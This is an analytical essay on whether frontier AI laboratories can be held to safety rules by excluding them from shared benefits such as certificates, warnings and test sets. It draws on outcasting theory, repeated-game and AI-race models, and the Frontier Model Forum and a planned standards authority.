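# Exclusion from shared benefits as a way to enforce rules on AI laboratories

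## What it means to enforce a rule by exclusion

Enforcement by exclusion means holding an organization to a set of rules by threatening to withhold what it gains from cooperating with others. Professional associations and treaty organizations have long relied on it, usually because they lack a state's power to fine, close or imprison. The method matters in AI because those now trying to set safety rules for frontier laboratories (companies developing models that are among the most capable of their time) often have no stronger way to enforce them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a shared standards body without government oversight that could open by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Six American companies also signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber,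 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but its safety steps are voluntary and it names no penalty.

### A skipped test

Suppose that five frontier laboratories have founded a governance body, an organization that sets rules for AI laboratories and judges whether they keep them. Under one of its rules, each member must test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and must show the body's staff the results before release. One member finishes a model in the same week as a rival, skips the test and releases. No statute stands behind the body. Its staff cannot fine the company, pull the model from sale or walk into the building with a warrant. (The members could have signed a contract that set fines in advance. Assume they did not.)

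The staff can still withhold what the body provides. If the body runs a channel where members warn one another about new ways to get past a model's safeguards, the staff can close the offender's account. If the body awards a certificate, they can withdraw it and publish the reason, and a hospital that buys only certified models will then buy from another supplier. The warnings, the certificate and the resulting sales are coordination benefits, which a laboratory has because others take part in a common arrangement. Exclusion means denying a laboratory some or all of those benefits because it broke or refused the rules. It can range from a month without warnings to expulsion.

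Some benefits of cooperation can't be used to enforce rules because nobody can be excluded from them. When four laboratories test carefully and a disaster becomes less likely, the fifth is safer too. Economists call this a public good. The body needs club goods, which many members can share with little loss to one another but from which they can exclude outsiders. James Buchanan gave the idea its standard form in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965), using the example of a shared swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost until the pool gets crowded, so the members have to decide how many people to let in. A warning about a new attack can go to more laboratories with almost no loss to those that already have it, and a password can keep others out, but it stays a club good only as long as nobody publishes it.

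The laboratory's loss also depends on its outside option, meaning what it can still get if it leaves the body or the members expel it. If membership is worth $50 million a year to a laboratory and it can get $40 million of that elsewhere, say from a commercial security firm, expulsion costs it only $10 million a year.

The threat of expulsion must also be credible, meaning that whoever makes it would have both reason and power to carry it out. Game theorists test for this by starting with the final decision, here whether to expel, and working backward. If one of five member laboratories releases an untested model, expelling it will not undo the release, and the other four will lose its warnings and its dues. If a pardon would leave them better off, and the fifth laboratory can foresee this, it will skip the test however severe the penalty in the charter. The four have reason to expel it only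 if something outweighs those losses, such as the expectation that after a pardon they would all start skipping tests. They also need the power to expel. A body whose charter has no expulsion clause lacks that power, and so may one whose members would break competition law by jointly shutting out a rival.

### Outcasting

International law has the same problem, because no world police force enforces most treaties. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), two professors at Yale Law School, argue that a legal system can also enforce its rules by "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership", which they call outcasting. The system often relies on people who are not its officials to deny those benefits. Hathaway and Shapiro were responding to skeptics who had concluded that treaties are not really law. They argue that these skeptics mistook one method of enforcement,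 the modern state's use of police and prisons, for the only one.

*Hathaway and Shapiro Respond Part II* (2011) restricts "outcasting" to the exclusion of those who have broken the rules, so a group that shuts someone out from prejudice is not enforcing anything. In *Enforcement and the Concept of Law* (2011), Joshua Kleinfeld argues for a narrower definition, in which outcasting is legal enforcement only when a rule requires or permits others to withhold the benefit. Public scorn, however painful, does not qualify. By that test, a governance body that expels a member under its charter is enforcing a rule, but customers who leave after bad headlines are not, even though losing the customers may well hurt the laboratory more.

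One of Hathaway and Shapiro's examples is medieval Iceland. From 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64, Iceland had a national assembly, the Allthing, with a legislature and courts, but no police, army or public prosecutor. Victims had to sue wrongdoers themselves. The court could order a fine of three marks for a petty offense and outlawry for a serious one. A lesser outlaw lost his property and had to leave the country for three years. A full outlaw had to leave for life, and the law treated him as if he were dead. Someone who did not pay a fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who did not leave became a full one.

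The community, not officials, carried this out by refusing the outlaw hospitality and help. The law gave people a motive to refuse, since anyone who harbored an outlaw risked outlawry himself. This ban mattered a good deal because it made it harder for the outlaw to find help elsewhere. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that people had trouble surviving on their own in a harsh country with little to spare, so the prospect of losing their neighbors' help was reason enough to take the law seriously.

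Iceland did not rely on exclusion alone, however. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty, and the man who had won the suit had a duty to do so. Killing was dangerous and most people were reluctant to try it, but it was still the most severe sanction. So Iceland is good evidence that a community can carry out sentences without a state, but much weaker evidence that exclusion alone would have been enough.

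The main objection to calling exclusion "enforcement" is that a sanction with no force behind it binds only those who choose to heed it. Hathaway and Shapiro replied that modern states themselves rely on exclusion to discipline their own officials. Congress cuts the budget of an agency that ignores its mandate, and voters remove a president from office, without sending in troops. Hathaway and Shapiro also distinguished sanctions by who must act for them to take effect. A government that recalls its diplomats or stops trading needs nothing from the country it is punishing. A port that orders a substandard tanker to stay at the dock, as a treaty on pollution from ships requires, needs the crew to obey, and must use force if they sail anyway. Exclusion is therefore stronger when the benefit is something others do for the excluded party than when it is permission for that party to do something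 itself.

A governance body can stop sending warnings to an expelled AI laboratory whether or not the laboratory agrees, but exclusion alone cannot stop the laboratory from training a model or putting one online.

The political scientist Gary Bass (2011), in *More Gary Bass on Hathaway and Shapiro*, granted that law without force exists but asked whether force might still be vastly more powerful. In 1996 the UN General Assembly backed a treaty banning nuclear tests by 158 votes to 3. India voted against it, although its leaders knew that they risked deeper isolation. They got away with it, since the United States later accepted India's nuclear status. Hathaway and Shapiro, in *Hathaway and Shapiro Respond* (2011), conceded that outcasting has limits, only some of which better design can fix. They seem to have the better argument about what counts as law, but they proved less about how strong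 outcasting is, since, as Kleinfeld pointed out, identifying a mechanism is different from showing that it works.

Peter Spiro (2011), in *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting*, doubted that the theory adds much for codes of conduct and for actors other than states, where sanctions are almost always informal. He noted that even treaty organizations rarely expel members. A club of AI laboratories is the sort of case Spiro had in mind. Still, the members need not be states for the mechanism to work, as long as membership brings benefits worth keeping and somebody is willing to take them away.

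### Three strengths of exclusion

How much exclusion hurts depends on what kind of thing the laboratory loses.

An expelled laboratory may lose only an advantage. If it no longer receives warnings or early drafts of new tests, it can still build and sell its models, but it has to work with less information or spend more to collect it. For a company with billions in revenue and its own security researchers, that may be a minor loss.

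Exclusion hurts a laboratory more when its rivals still have the benefit and customers demand it, because the laboratory's sales then go to those rivals. Suppose that banks begin asking for the body's certificate in their contracts. If only one laboratory in six holds the certificate, few banks can insist on it, and the other five laboratories lose little by lacking it. Once five hold it, a bank can insist on it and still have five suppliers to choose from, so the sixth laboratory has to explain to every bank it approaches why it has no certificate. Hathaway and Shapiro observed something similar among states, where exclusion does more harm as the group doing the excluding grows.

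The most serious thing a firm can lose is permission to operate. American securities brokers face this threat because they generally need membership in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to deal with the public. FINRA, an industry body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, can expel a firm that breaks its rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the laboratories have taken FINRA as the model for their planned body. Without a statute that makes membership a condition of doing business, that body would lack FINRA's power to take away a firm's permission to operate. A laboratory can physically release a model without permission, so a ban works only if courts and regulators will act against a laboratory that does.

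A benefit can change in strength over time. A certificate might begin as a minor advantage in advertising, become something that insurers and large customers expect, and end up as a legal condition for release. The body's threat to withhold the certificate would grow stronger at each step, even if its own rules never changed.

### What the threat depends on

Whether the prospect of exclusion will make a laboratory follow a rule depends on four things. Hathaway and Shapiro give an example of each in their account of where outcasting fails among states.

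The force of exclusion depends first on the value of what the body withholds, since a laboratory that gets little from membership has little to lose. By 2011, for example, Burma was so isolated and under sanctions from so many countries that there were few benefits of cooperation left to withdraw.

Someone also has to detect the breach. Rules against dumping oil at sea have long been hard to enforce because investigators struggle to connect the pollution to the ship that caused it. A skipped safety test leaves even less visible evidence because the released model may look the same to its users whether or not the test was run. The body therefore needs access to test records or information from an insider.

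To enforce a rule by exclusion, the other members must have both the will and the legal power to exclude the violator. Antigua had the legal power but had not used it as of 2011. It had won a case at the World Trade Organization over American restrictions on internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth up to $21 million a year. That was a small fraction of what Antigua had asked for, and the United States supplied 58 percent of its imports, so retaliating would have hurt Antigua far more than the United States. A small laboratory that depends on a larger member for computing power would face much the same choice. Laboratories might also have the will but lack the legal power, because competition law can forbid a group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with another firm.

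Finally, exclusion puts less pressure on a party that can get similar benefits elsewhere. When other governments tried to isolate North Korea, Sudan and Zimbabwe, China was ready to do business with them, and Hathaway and Shapiro concluded that this severely undermined the pressure. An expelled laboratory might likewise hire a private testing firm, buy its own insurance and sell to customers who have never asked for a certificate.

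## When a laboratory loses more by breaking the rule than it gains

A laboratory that cares only about money will keep a safety rule if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. The two costs are hard to compare because the laboratory is certain to pay for compliance every year, while expulsion comes later, if at all. The theory of repeated games, which covers parties who deal with one another again and again, gives a way to compare them.

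### The compliance condition

The comparison needs five quantities:

- b is what membership is worth to the laboratory in a year, beyond its outside option.
- c is what compliance costs it in a year, including sales lost to delay.
- p is the chance that the governance body finds a breach in the year it happens.
- q is the chance that the members exclude the laboratory once the body has found the breach.
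- d is the weight the laboratory gives to a dollar next year against a dollar today. At d = 0.9, it would trade next year's dollar for 90 cents now.

A laboratory that always complies gains b − c each year. Next year's gain counts d times as much as this year's, the following year's d² times as much, and so on, so the gains add up to (b − c)/(1 − d).

A laboratory that breaches every year saves c and collects b until the members expel it. Suppose expulsion is permanent and takes effect at the end of the year. The members expel the laboratory in any year with probability pq, so with probability 1 − pq it starts the next year in the same position. If V is the value of that position, then V = b + d(1 − pq)V, so V = b/(1 − d(1 − pq)). The years after expulsion add nothing, because b counts only what membership is worth beyond the outside option.

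Compliance pays when (b − c)/(1 − d) is at least b/(1 − d(1 − pq)). Solving for c gives the largest yearly cost that the laboratory will bear:

c ≤ b × dpq / (1 − d + dpq)

If the body has a 50 percent chance each year of finding a breach, and the members have a 40 percent chance of then acting on it, a laboratory that cheats faces a 20 percent chance of expulsion each year and can expect to remain a member for five years. If membership is worth $100 million a year, a patient laboratory (d = 0.9) will spend up to about $64 million a year on compliance, while an impatient one (d = 0.5) will spend only about $17 million. If the rule costs $40 million a year, the patient laboratory complies, because complying is worth $600 million to it and cheating $357 million. The impatient laboratory cheats, because complying is worth only $120 million to it and cheating $167 million.

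If the body found every breach, the two limits would rise to $78 million and $29 million. If the members also expelled every offender, the limits would be $90 million and $50 million, still short of the full $100 million because a cheat keeps one year's benefits before it has to leave. No amount of enforcement can make a laboratory bear a cost greater than what membership is worth to it. Some economic models assume perfect enforcement. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), for example, finds under that assumption that audits and fines lead AI providers to invest more in safety.

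A shorter exclusion deters less. If the members suspend an offender for a year and then readmit it, the patient laboratory's limit drops from $64 million to about $15 million, and the impatient one's from $17 million to about $9 million. Members can agree on suspension more easily than on expulsion, but suspension loses most of the deterrent effect on patient laboratories, which are the ones that expulsion could otherwise keep to the rule.

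### A race that may end soon

The value of d depends on both interest rates and whether the laboratory thinks membership will still matter next year. Interest rates alone would not make a company discount next year's money by half. Suppose they would put d at 0.9, but the laboratory sees a 44 percent chance each year that the race will end, leaving certificates and shared warnings worthless to it. Then d falls to 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5, and an ordinary company acts like the impatient laboratory in the example.

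People who work on AI take such short horizons seriously. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which three racing laboratories take only 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that expected this would care little about losing its certificate in year five. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had already noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that very rapid progress would make responsible development more like a game played once, which gives developers less reason to cooperate.

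A known final date makes cheating even harder to prevent, because nobody can punish a cheat after the last round, so everyone cheats in it. Since everyone will cheat then regardless, good behavior in the round before earns nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To prevent this, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, propose letting every player deposit money with a neutral intermediary in each round. The intermediary returns the money at the end unless the player has cheated. The stake has to be at least as large as what a player could gain by cheating in the final round, but players pay it in installments, which keeps the cost to them small. In a simple two-player game, two or three rounds can be enough.

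A governance body could ask its members for deposits of this kind, though that would be a fine collected in advance rather than exclusion. The deposits would also have to be larger than the theory suggests, because in the model everyone sees every move. If a laboratory that cheats had only a 20 percent chance of losing its deposit, the deposit would have to be five times the gain from cheating.

*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a different idea of equilibrium, under which cooperation need not unravel in this way, even in a game of known length. But the game must be long enough that the loss from one round of punishment, multiplied by the number of rounds after the first, is at least twice the gain from cheating once. If the gain from cheating is five times the loss from a round of punishment, the game must last at least eleven rounds.

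### One decisive gain

So far the laboratory has saved the same modest sum every year. A skipped test might instead bring one large gain, such as getting to market before a rival. Call that gain G, and suppose the laboratory would otherwise comply. With probability pq it loses its membership from next year on, which is worth d(b − c)/(1 − d) today. It will resist the temptation only if

G ≤ pq × d(b − c)/(1 − d)

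If compliance costs $20 million a year and the other numbers stay the same, the patient laboratory will follow the rule unless breaking it would gain more than $144 million. The impatient laboratory's threshold is $16 million. If detection and expulsion were both certain, the thresholds would be $720 million and $80 million.

Gan's model suggests how large the temptation to break the rule could be. Three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with one third when all three are level. By the same formula, a one-month lead raises the chance from 33.3 to 35 percent. If the prize is worth $100 billion, that increase is worth about $1.7 billion, more than twice what the patient laboratory would give up under perfect enforcement. Winning may also weaken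 the punishment, since a company that dominates the market may no longer need the body's certificate to find customers.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not measure the real race. Gan chose the sensitivity of the contest so that the model's laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The prize also matters less when Gan assumes that racing is less dangerous. If racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, competition for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the chance is 25 percent, it accounts for 44 percent. The rest of the extra risk arises because each laboratory ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

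Even without a decisive prize, the sums in the worked example are small for a leading laboratory. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A membership worth $100 million a year would equal less than one day's revenue. If following a rule cost the company 1 percent of its revenue, or $500 million a year, membership would have to be worth about $780 million a year at d = 0.9 and $3 billion at d = 0.5. A certificate that large customers insist on might be worth that much, but shared warnings would not.

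Statutory fines are too small to fill the gap. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes. If a state fined the laboratory in the worked example $1 million for every breach that the body found, the most the laboratory would spend on compliance would rise by about $0.2 million a year at d = 0.9, and by $0.4 million at d = 0.5. Losing a $100 million membership is a much more serious threat, but still not enough to enforce a rule that is very expensive to follow.

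### Rivals who stop holding back

Members of a governance body can also punish a cheat by ending their own restraint, which requires no vote or expulsion clause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too, though Amodei thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, opens with that exchange and models when the fear of a renewed race could enforce restraint.

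In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each firm's strategy is to keep pace with safety research as long as the other does, and to race forever once the other stops. Unless the danger is so great that firms would hold back anyway, this strategy keeps both from racing if and only if each would earn more from permanent restraint than from a permanent race.

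Whether restraint can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the speed of all-out development. If the hazard of racing, measured on the same scale, is below 0.5, restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may settle into either restraint or racing, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down even if its rival never did. Patience helps sustain restraint, as it does in the compliance condition, unless the hazard stays the same however far the firms get ahead of safety.

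The threat is weaker when firms are slow to notice a breach. If a firm can develop a model in secret for a year before its rival sees it, then in the same example it gains a lead worth six months of all-out development, which the rival's late response cannot undo. *Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar result for firms deciding when to stop altogether. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing can sustain itself until disaster. But at intermediate levels of trust, faster news can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

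Gan is more pessimistic and concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. The disagreement comes largely from whether laboratories can react to one another during the race. In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one level of research effort for the whole race, so laboratories cannot punish one another. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch one another and respond as they go. Their model is more realistic in this respect, since real laboratories can respond, but it has only two firms and, in its basic form, assumes that each sees exactly what the other is doing.

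Gan's results are still useful for judging what happens if only some laboratories keep a rule. If one of three slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only a little, and the risk of catastrophe falls by 27 percent as much as it would if all three slowed. Rules about safety work have a different weakness, which is that laboratories undo part of the benefit by racing faster. When Gan makes every laboratory raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. Expelling laboratories that skip the safety work would not stop the rest from racing faster.

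If the other members carried out their threat to race, they would answer one unsafe release with more unsafe releases, and the public would bear much of the danger. Expulsion at least punishes the offender without requiring the other members to abandon their safeguards.

### Pledges in an evolutionary race

The models above assume that firms calculate far ahead. Evolutionary game theory makes a much weaker assumption, that players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and studies which habits spread through a population as a result. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to compare sanctions that apply to everyone with sanctions that apply only to teams that have promised to be safe.

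In the model, two teams race through about 100 rounds of development toward a large prize. A team that works safely gives up some of its payoff in every round and moves at speed 1. A team that cuts corners avoids this loss and moves at speed 1.5, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. If the chance of disaster is above 78 percent, safe habits spread by themselves. If it is below 33 percent, unsafe habits spread, and the teams are better off because they both finish sooner. The dilemma arises between these two values, where two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones, but unsafe habits spread because an unsafe team racing against a safe one takes the whole prize.

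Before each race the teams may pledge to work safely. The pledge binds only if both sign. Han and colleagues allow for five strategies:

| Strategy | Signs the pledge? | How it develops | Punishes a partner that breaks the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS-in | Yes | Safely if both sign, otherwise unsafely | No |
| AS-out | No | Always safely | No |
| AU-in | Yes | Always unsafely | No |
| AU-out | No | Always unsafely | No |
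| PS | Yes | Safely if both sign, otherwise unsafely | Yes |

Punishment slows the offender down. Under peer sanctions, the team that kept its word punishes the offender and loses some speed itself. Under institutional sanctions, an outside body such as the European Union slows the offender without slowing the other team, so the model does not include PS.

Sanctions that apply to every unsafe team can suppress fast development even where the risk is low and the teams would gain from it. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. When sanctions apply only to teams that signed, AU-out takes over at low risk, because these teams develop fast without signing and so are never punished. PS takes over in the lower part of the dilemma range, and AS-out at higher risks. Institutional sanctions produce much the same pattern, although weaker ones do less to keep teams developing safely in the dilemma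 range.

Teams sign even though those that refuse face no sanction, because PS works unsafely against any team that hasn't signed. A team that stays out loses the chance to race against a careful rival, which was what made cutting corners so profitable. In effect, the signers withhold a coordination benefit from it, namely their own restraint.

The model is also hardest to apply here. In a race between two teams, a signer can be careful toward one opponent and careless toward the next. But if a laboratory that releases a single AI model to the whole world drops its safety tests because one rival did not sign, it drops them for everyone. Han and colleagues expect races among more players to lead to the same broad conclusions, but they leave commitments among many players to later work.

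Han and colleagues also find that their scheme fails when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat. In that case, teams that sign the pledge and then break it, a strategy labelled AU-in, survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead. Their claim of over-regulation also needs care, because a disaster in their model hurts only the team that took the risk. If a disaster could also hurt the public, rules that apply to everyone might still be justified in a low-risk race. The sanction they studied slows a laboratory's work, which a governance body might do by cutting off shared computing power, but hardly by withdrawing a certificate.

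*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (a 2026 review) objects more broadly that models of AI races concentrate on winner-takes-all contests and leave out the social setting, such as users' expectations and regulators' scrutiny. Those pressures could make good standing worth more to a laboratory than the models assume.

### How people play the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game for at least five rounds. After that, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate pay. But each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

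The setback works rather like a penalty, so the compliance condition predicts that a higher maximum will produce safer play. But raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. The rival's choices mattered more. The 338 participants in the main analysis were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their rival had, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead.

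Fernández Domingos and Han examined these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the patterns are less certain. Volunteers in an experiment are also only a rough guide to how corporate boards behave. Still, the patterns suggest that a laboratory that would lose money by cheating may cheat anyway once it sees a rival pull ahead by doing so, a risk the compliance condition leaves out. A governance body that lets one breach go unpunished could then lose the compliance of more than one member.

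### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked beyond penalties to everything that affects whether a laboratory will cooperate. They identified five conditions that help:

- High trust: each laboratory thinks the others will probably cooperate.
- Shared upside: all of them gain a lot if everyone does.
- Low exposure: a laboratory that cooperates alone does not lose much.
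- Low advantage: a laboratory that cheats alone does not gain much.
- Shared downside: all of them do badly if everyone cheats.

Exclusion works mainly by reducing the advantage of cheating alone, but it also needs trust. For example, two laboratories might each earn $30 million if both test their models and $10 million if neither does. If only one tests, it earns nothing and the other earns $40 million. Each laboratory then earns more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. If the prospect of exclusion takes $20 million, on average, from a laboratory that cheats alone, testing becomes the better choice when the other laboratory tests ($30 million against $20 million). Skipping is still better when the other laboratory skips ($10 million against nothing), because no laboratory in good standing is left to exclude them. A laboratory will therefore test only if it thinks its rival is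 at least 50% likely to test.

The other conditions can lower that threshold. If the members paid $5 million to a laboratory that ended up testing alone, a one-in-three chance would be enough. A new governance body may find it easier to offer this compensation than to impose a harsher penalty, particularly before anyone has seen it expel a member.

Close competition makes breaking the rule more attractive, because a laboratory just behind the leader has more to gain from a single shortcut. But Askell and colleagues were fairly hopeful about races with many rounds, because laboratories then have time to build trust and reason to fear retaliation. They suggested that laboratories open their work to one another gradually, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any one step. They also proposed rewards for good conduct, such as early access to the newest generation of computing power. A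 laboratory that lost this access would fall behind its rivals as well as lose money, so early access is one of the few benefits that could matter even to a company that expects the race to end soon.

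## Withholding shared standards, tests and safety information

Early access to computing power would be a strong benefit to withhold, but no governance body can offer it yet. Laboratories now mostly share standards, warnings and tests. Some of these are public goods, which nobody can withhold from outsiders. Others are club goods, which can be limited to members, though a leading laboratory could pay to replace many of them itself. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by six large American companies, already supplies several of these goods, so it gives a fair idea of how much a laboratory would lose if it were expelled now.

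### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. It is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

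The Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. They must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that their safety reviews can delay or stop a release. They must also support outside evaluations and commit to at least three years of funding. A model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company nearly a year behind the leader can still join.

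These conditions would make decent rules of conduct if the Forum kept checking them and expelled members that no longer met them, but the published criteria include no procedure for either. Unless the members have agreed on one privately, a company that stops letting safety reviews delay its releases has little reason to fear expulsion.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, is not a member. Futurism's *Extracurricular Clubhouse* noted at the Forum's founding that xAI and Meta were both outside it. Meta joined the next year, but xAI was still missing from the list of members in the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May. A company can be absent without anyone having excluded it, so this is not a case of enforcement. It does suggest that a well-funded developer can do without membership, since xAI has gone on building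 large models throughout.

The benefit that comes closest to a club good is confidential information. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of it:

- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it
- dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

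The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limited information sharing to members "at this stage". Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design a test or block a known attack. By February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance and build test data on requests that could serve either honest research or an attack.

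The same update announced a plan to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. That would probably make AI safer, but it would also make membership less valuable. If outsiders can get the warnings, the Forum can no longer use them to discipline members unless it attaches conditions to outsiders' access.

### What a body can keep from an outsider

The Forum cannot stop anyone from using a standard once it is published. In late 2026 the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* set out a public method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. Assessors score the capability that the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the technique, and how easily someone could discover it. A laboratory that the members expelled could still use this method. The Forum could keep future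 standards secret, but then customers and outside auditors could not check whether anyone met them. Secrecy would also stop careless laboratories from copying the standards, which a safety body wants them to do.

Members can easily withhold a vote on the standards. The Forum is taking public comments on its rating method until December 21, 2026, and will then review them in consultation with its members. An outsider can therefore submit an argument but can't take part when the members decide.

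Losing a vote on a standard is serious for an expelled laboratory only once customers or regulators require the standard. Suppose the members write a rule requiring a test that four of them already run and that an expelled fifth laboratory would need six months to build. The fifth laboratory can ignore the test if no customer or regulator asks for it, but if hospitals and banks start requiring the test, the laboratory's sales to them will be delayed by six months because of a rule its rivals wrote.

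The staff can stop sending confidential reports to an excluded laboratory. A leading laboratory has its own researchers and commercial suppliers, so it would mainly lose time, learning of some attacks only after they had reached its own model.

Some reports have more direct commercial value. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts at distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) that violated their terms of service. US officials estimate that such copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026).

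Suppose the true figure is $3 billion and the three laboratories bear it equally. If the shared reports let each laboratory prevent a tenth of its losses, beyond what it could prevent alone, they are worth $100 million a year to each. That equals the value of membership in the earlier worked example. The equal split and the tenth are guesses, but they show that information about copying could be worth more to a laboratory than most of what the Forum provides for safety.

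Expelling a member also deprives the others of information, because each member contributes reports as well as receiving them. If all six members contribute equally, each receives reports from five companies. An expelled member loses all five streams of reports and each remaining member loses one, so the remaining members together lose as many streams as the expelled one. They lose more if the expelled laboratory has the most users and so sees the most attacks.

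**Test sets** are easier to keep private than standards. There are also good reasons to keep them private, since a published set of questions about dangerous biology could help an attacker, and developers could train their models on the answers. But the governance body often does not control the tests, so it cannot withhold them. The AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages, supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. A team at the nonprofit SecureBio developed the test, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get it, so a laboratory expelled from the Forum might still have access. Another of the fund's projects has produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and their release is pending a review for hazardous information.

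A leading laboratory could commission its own test questions from biologists, but it could not easily produce a score that others would accept as comparable with its rivals'.

An industry body could also run the tests itself and refuse to test an expelled laboratory's models. A testing service would be harder to copy than a list of questions. But the laboratory would have an attractive alternative in the United States, where the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models. Participation is voluntary, and the government is looking for participants. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to submit its models in June 2026. An industry body has no say over who may use a government program.

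Members could pool computing power for tests and deny it to an offender, though the Forum could not pay for much of it out of $3 million a year. Losing access to even a well-funded pool would do little harm to a leading laboratory, because it already owns or rents the computers on which it trained its model, and testing usually needs far less computing power than training. The loss might hurt a smaller developer badly. Shared computing power for training would be a greater loss, but rivals who compete for the same chips have little reason to pool them.

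### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would go further than the Forum. The plan grew out of a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July 2026. The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei publicly called for laboratories to coordinate on testing and auditing on September 12, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

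The companies had first hoped for a partnership with the federal government, and the White House had drafted an executive order to create one. That effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three laboratories to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The planned authority would therefore be organized like FINRA but without a government supervisor, so no agency could order it to discipline a founding laboratory or overturn the unfair expulsion of a competitor.

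According to 李, the authority's main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to test ever more complex models and wanted to supplement the government's tests.

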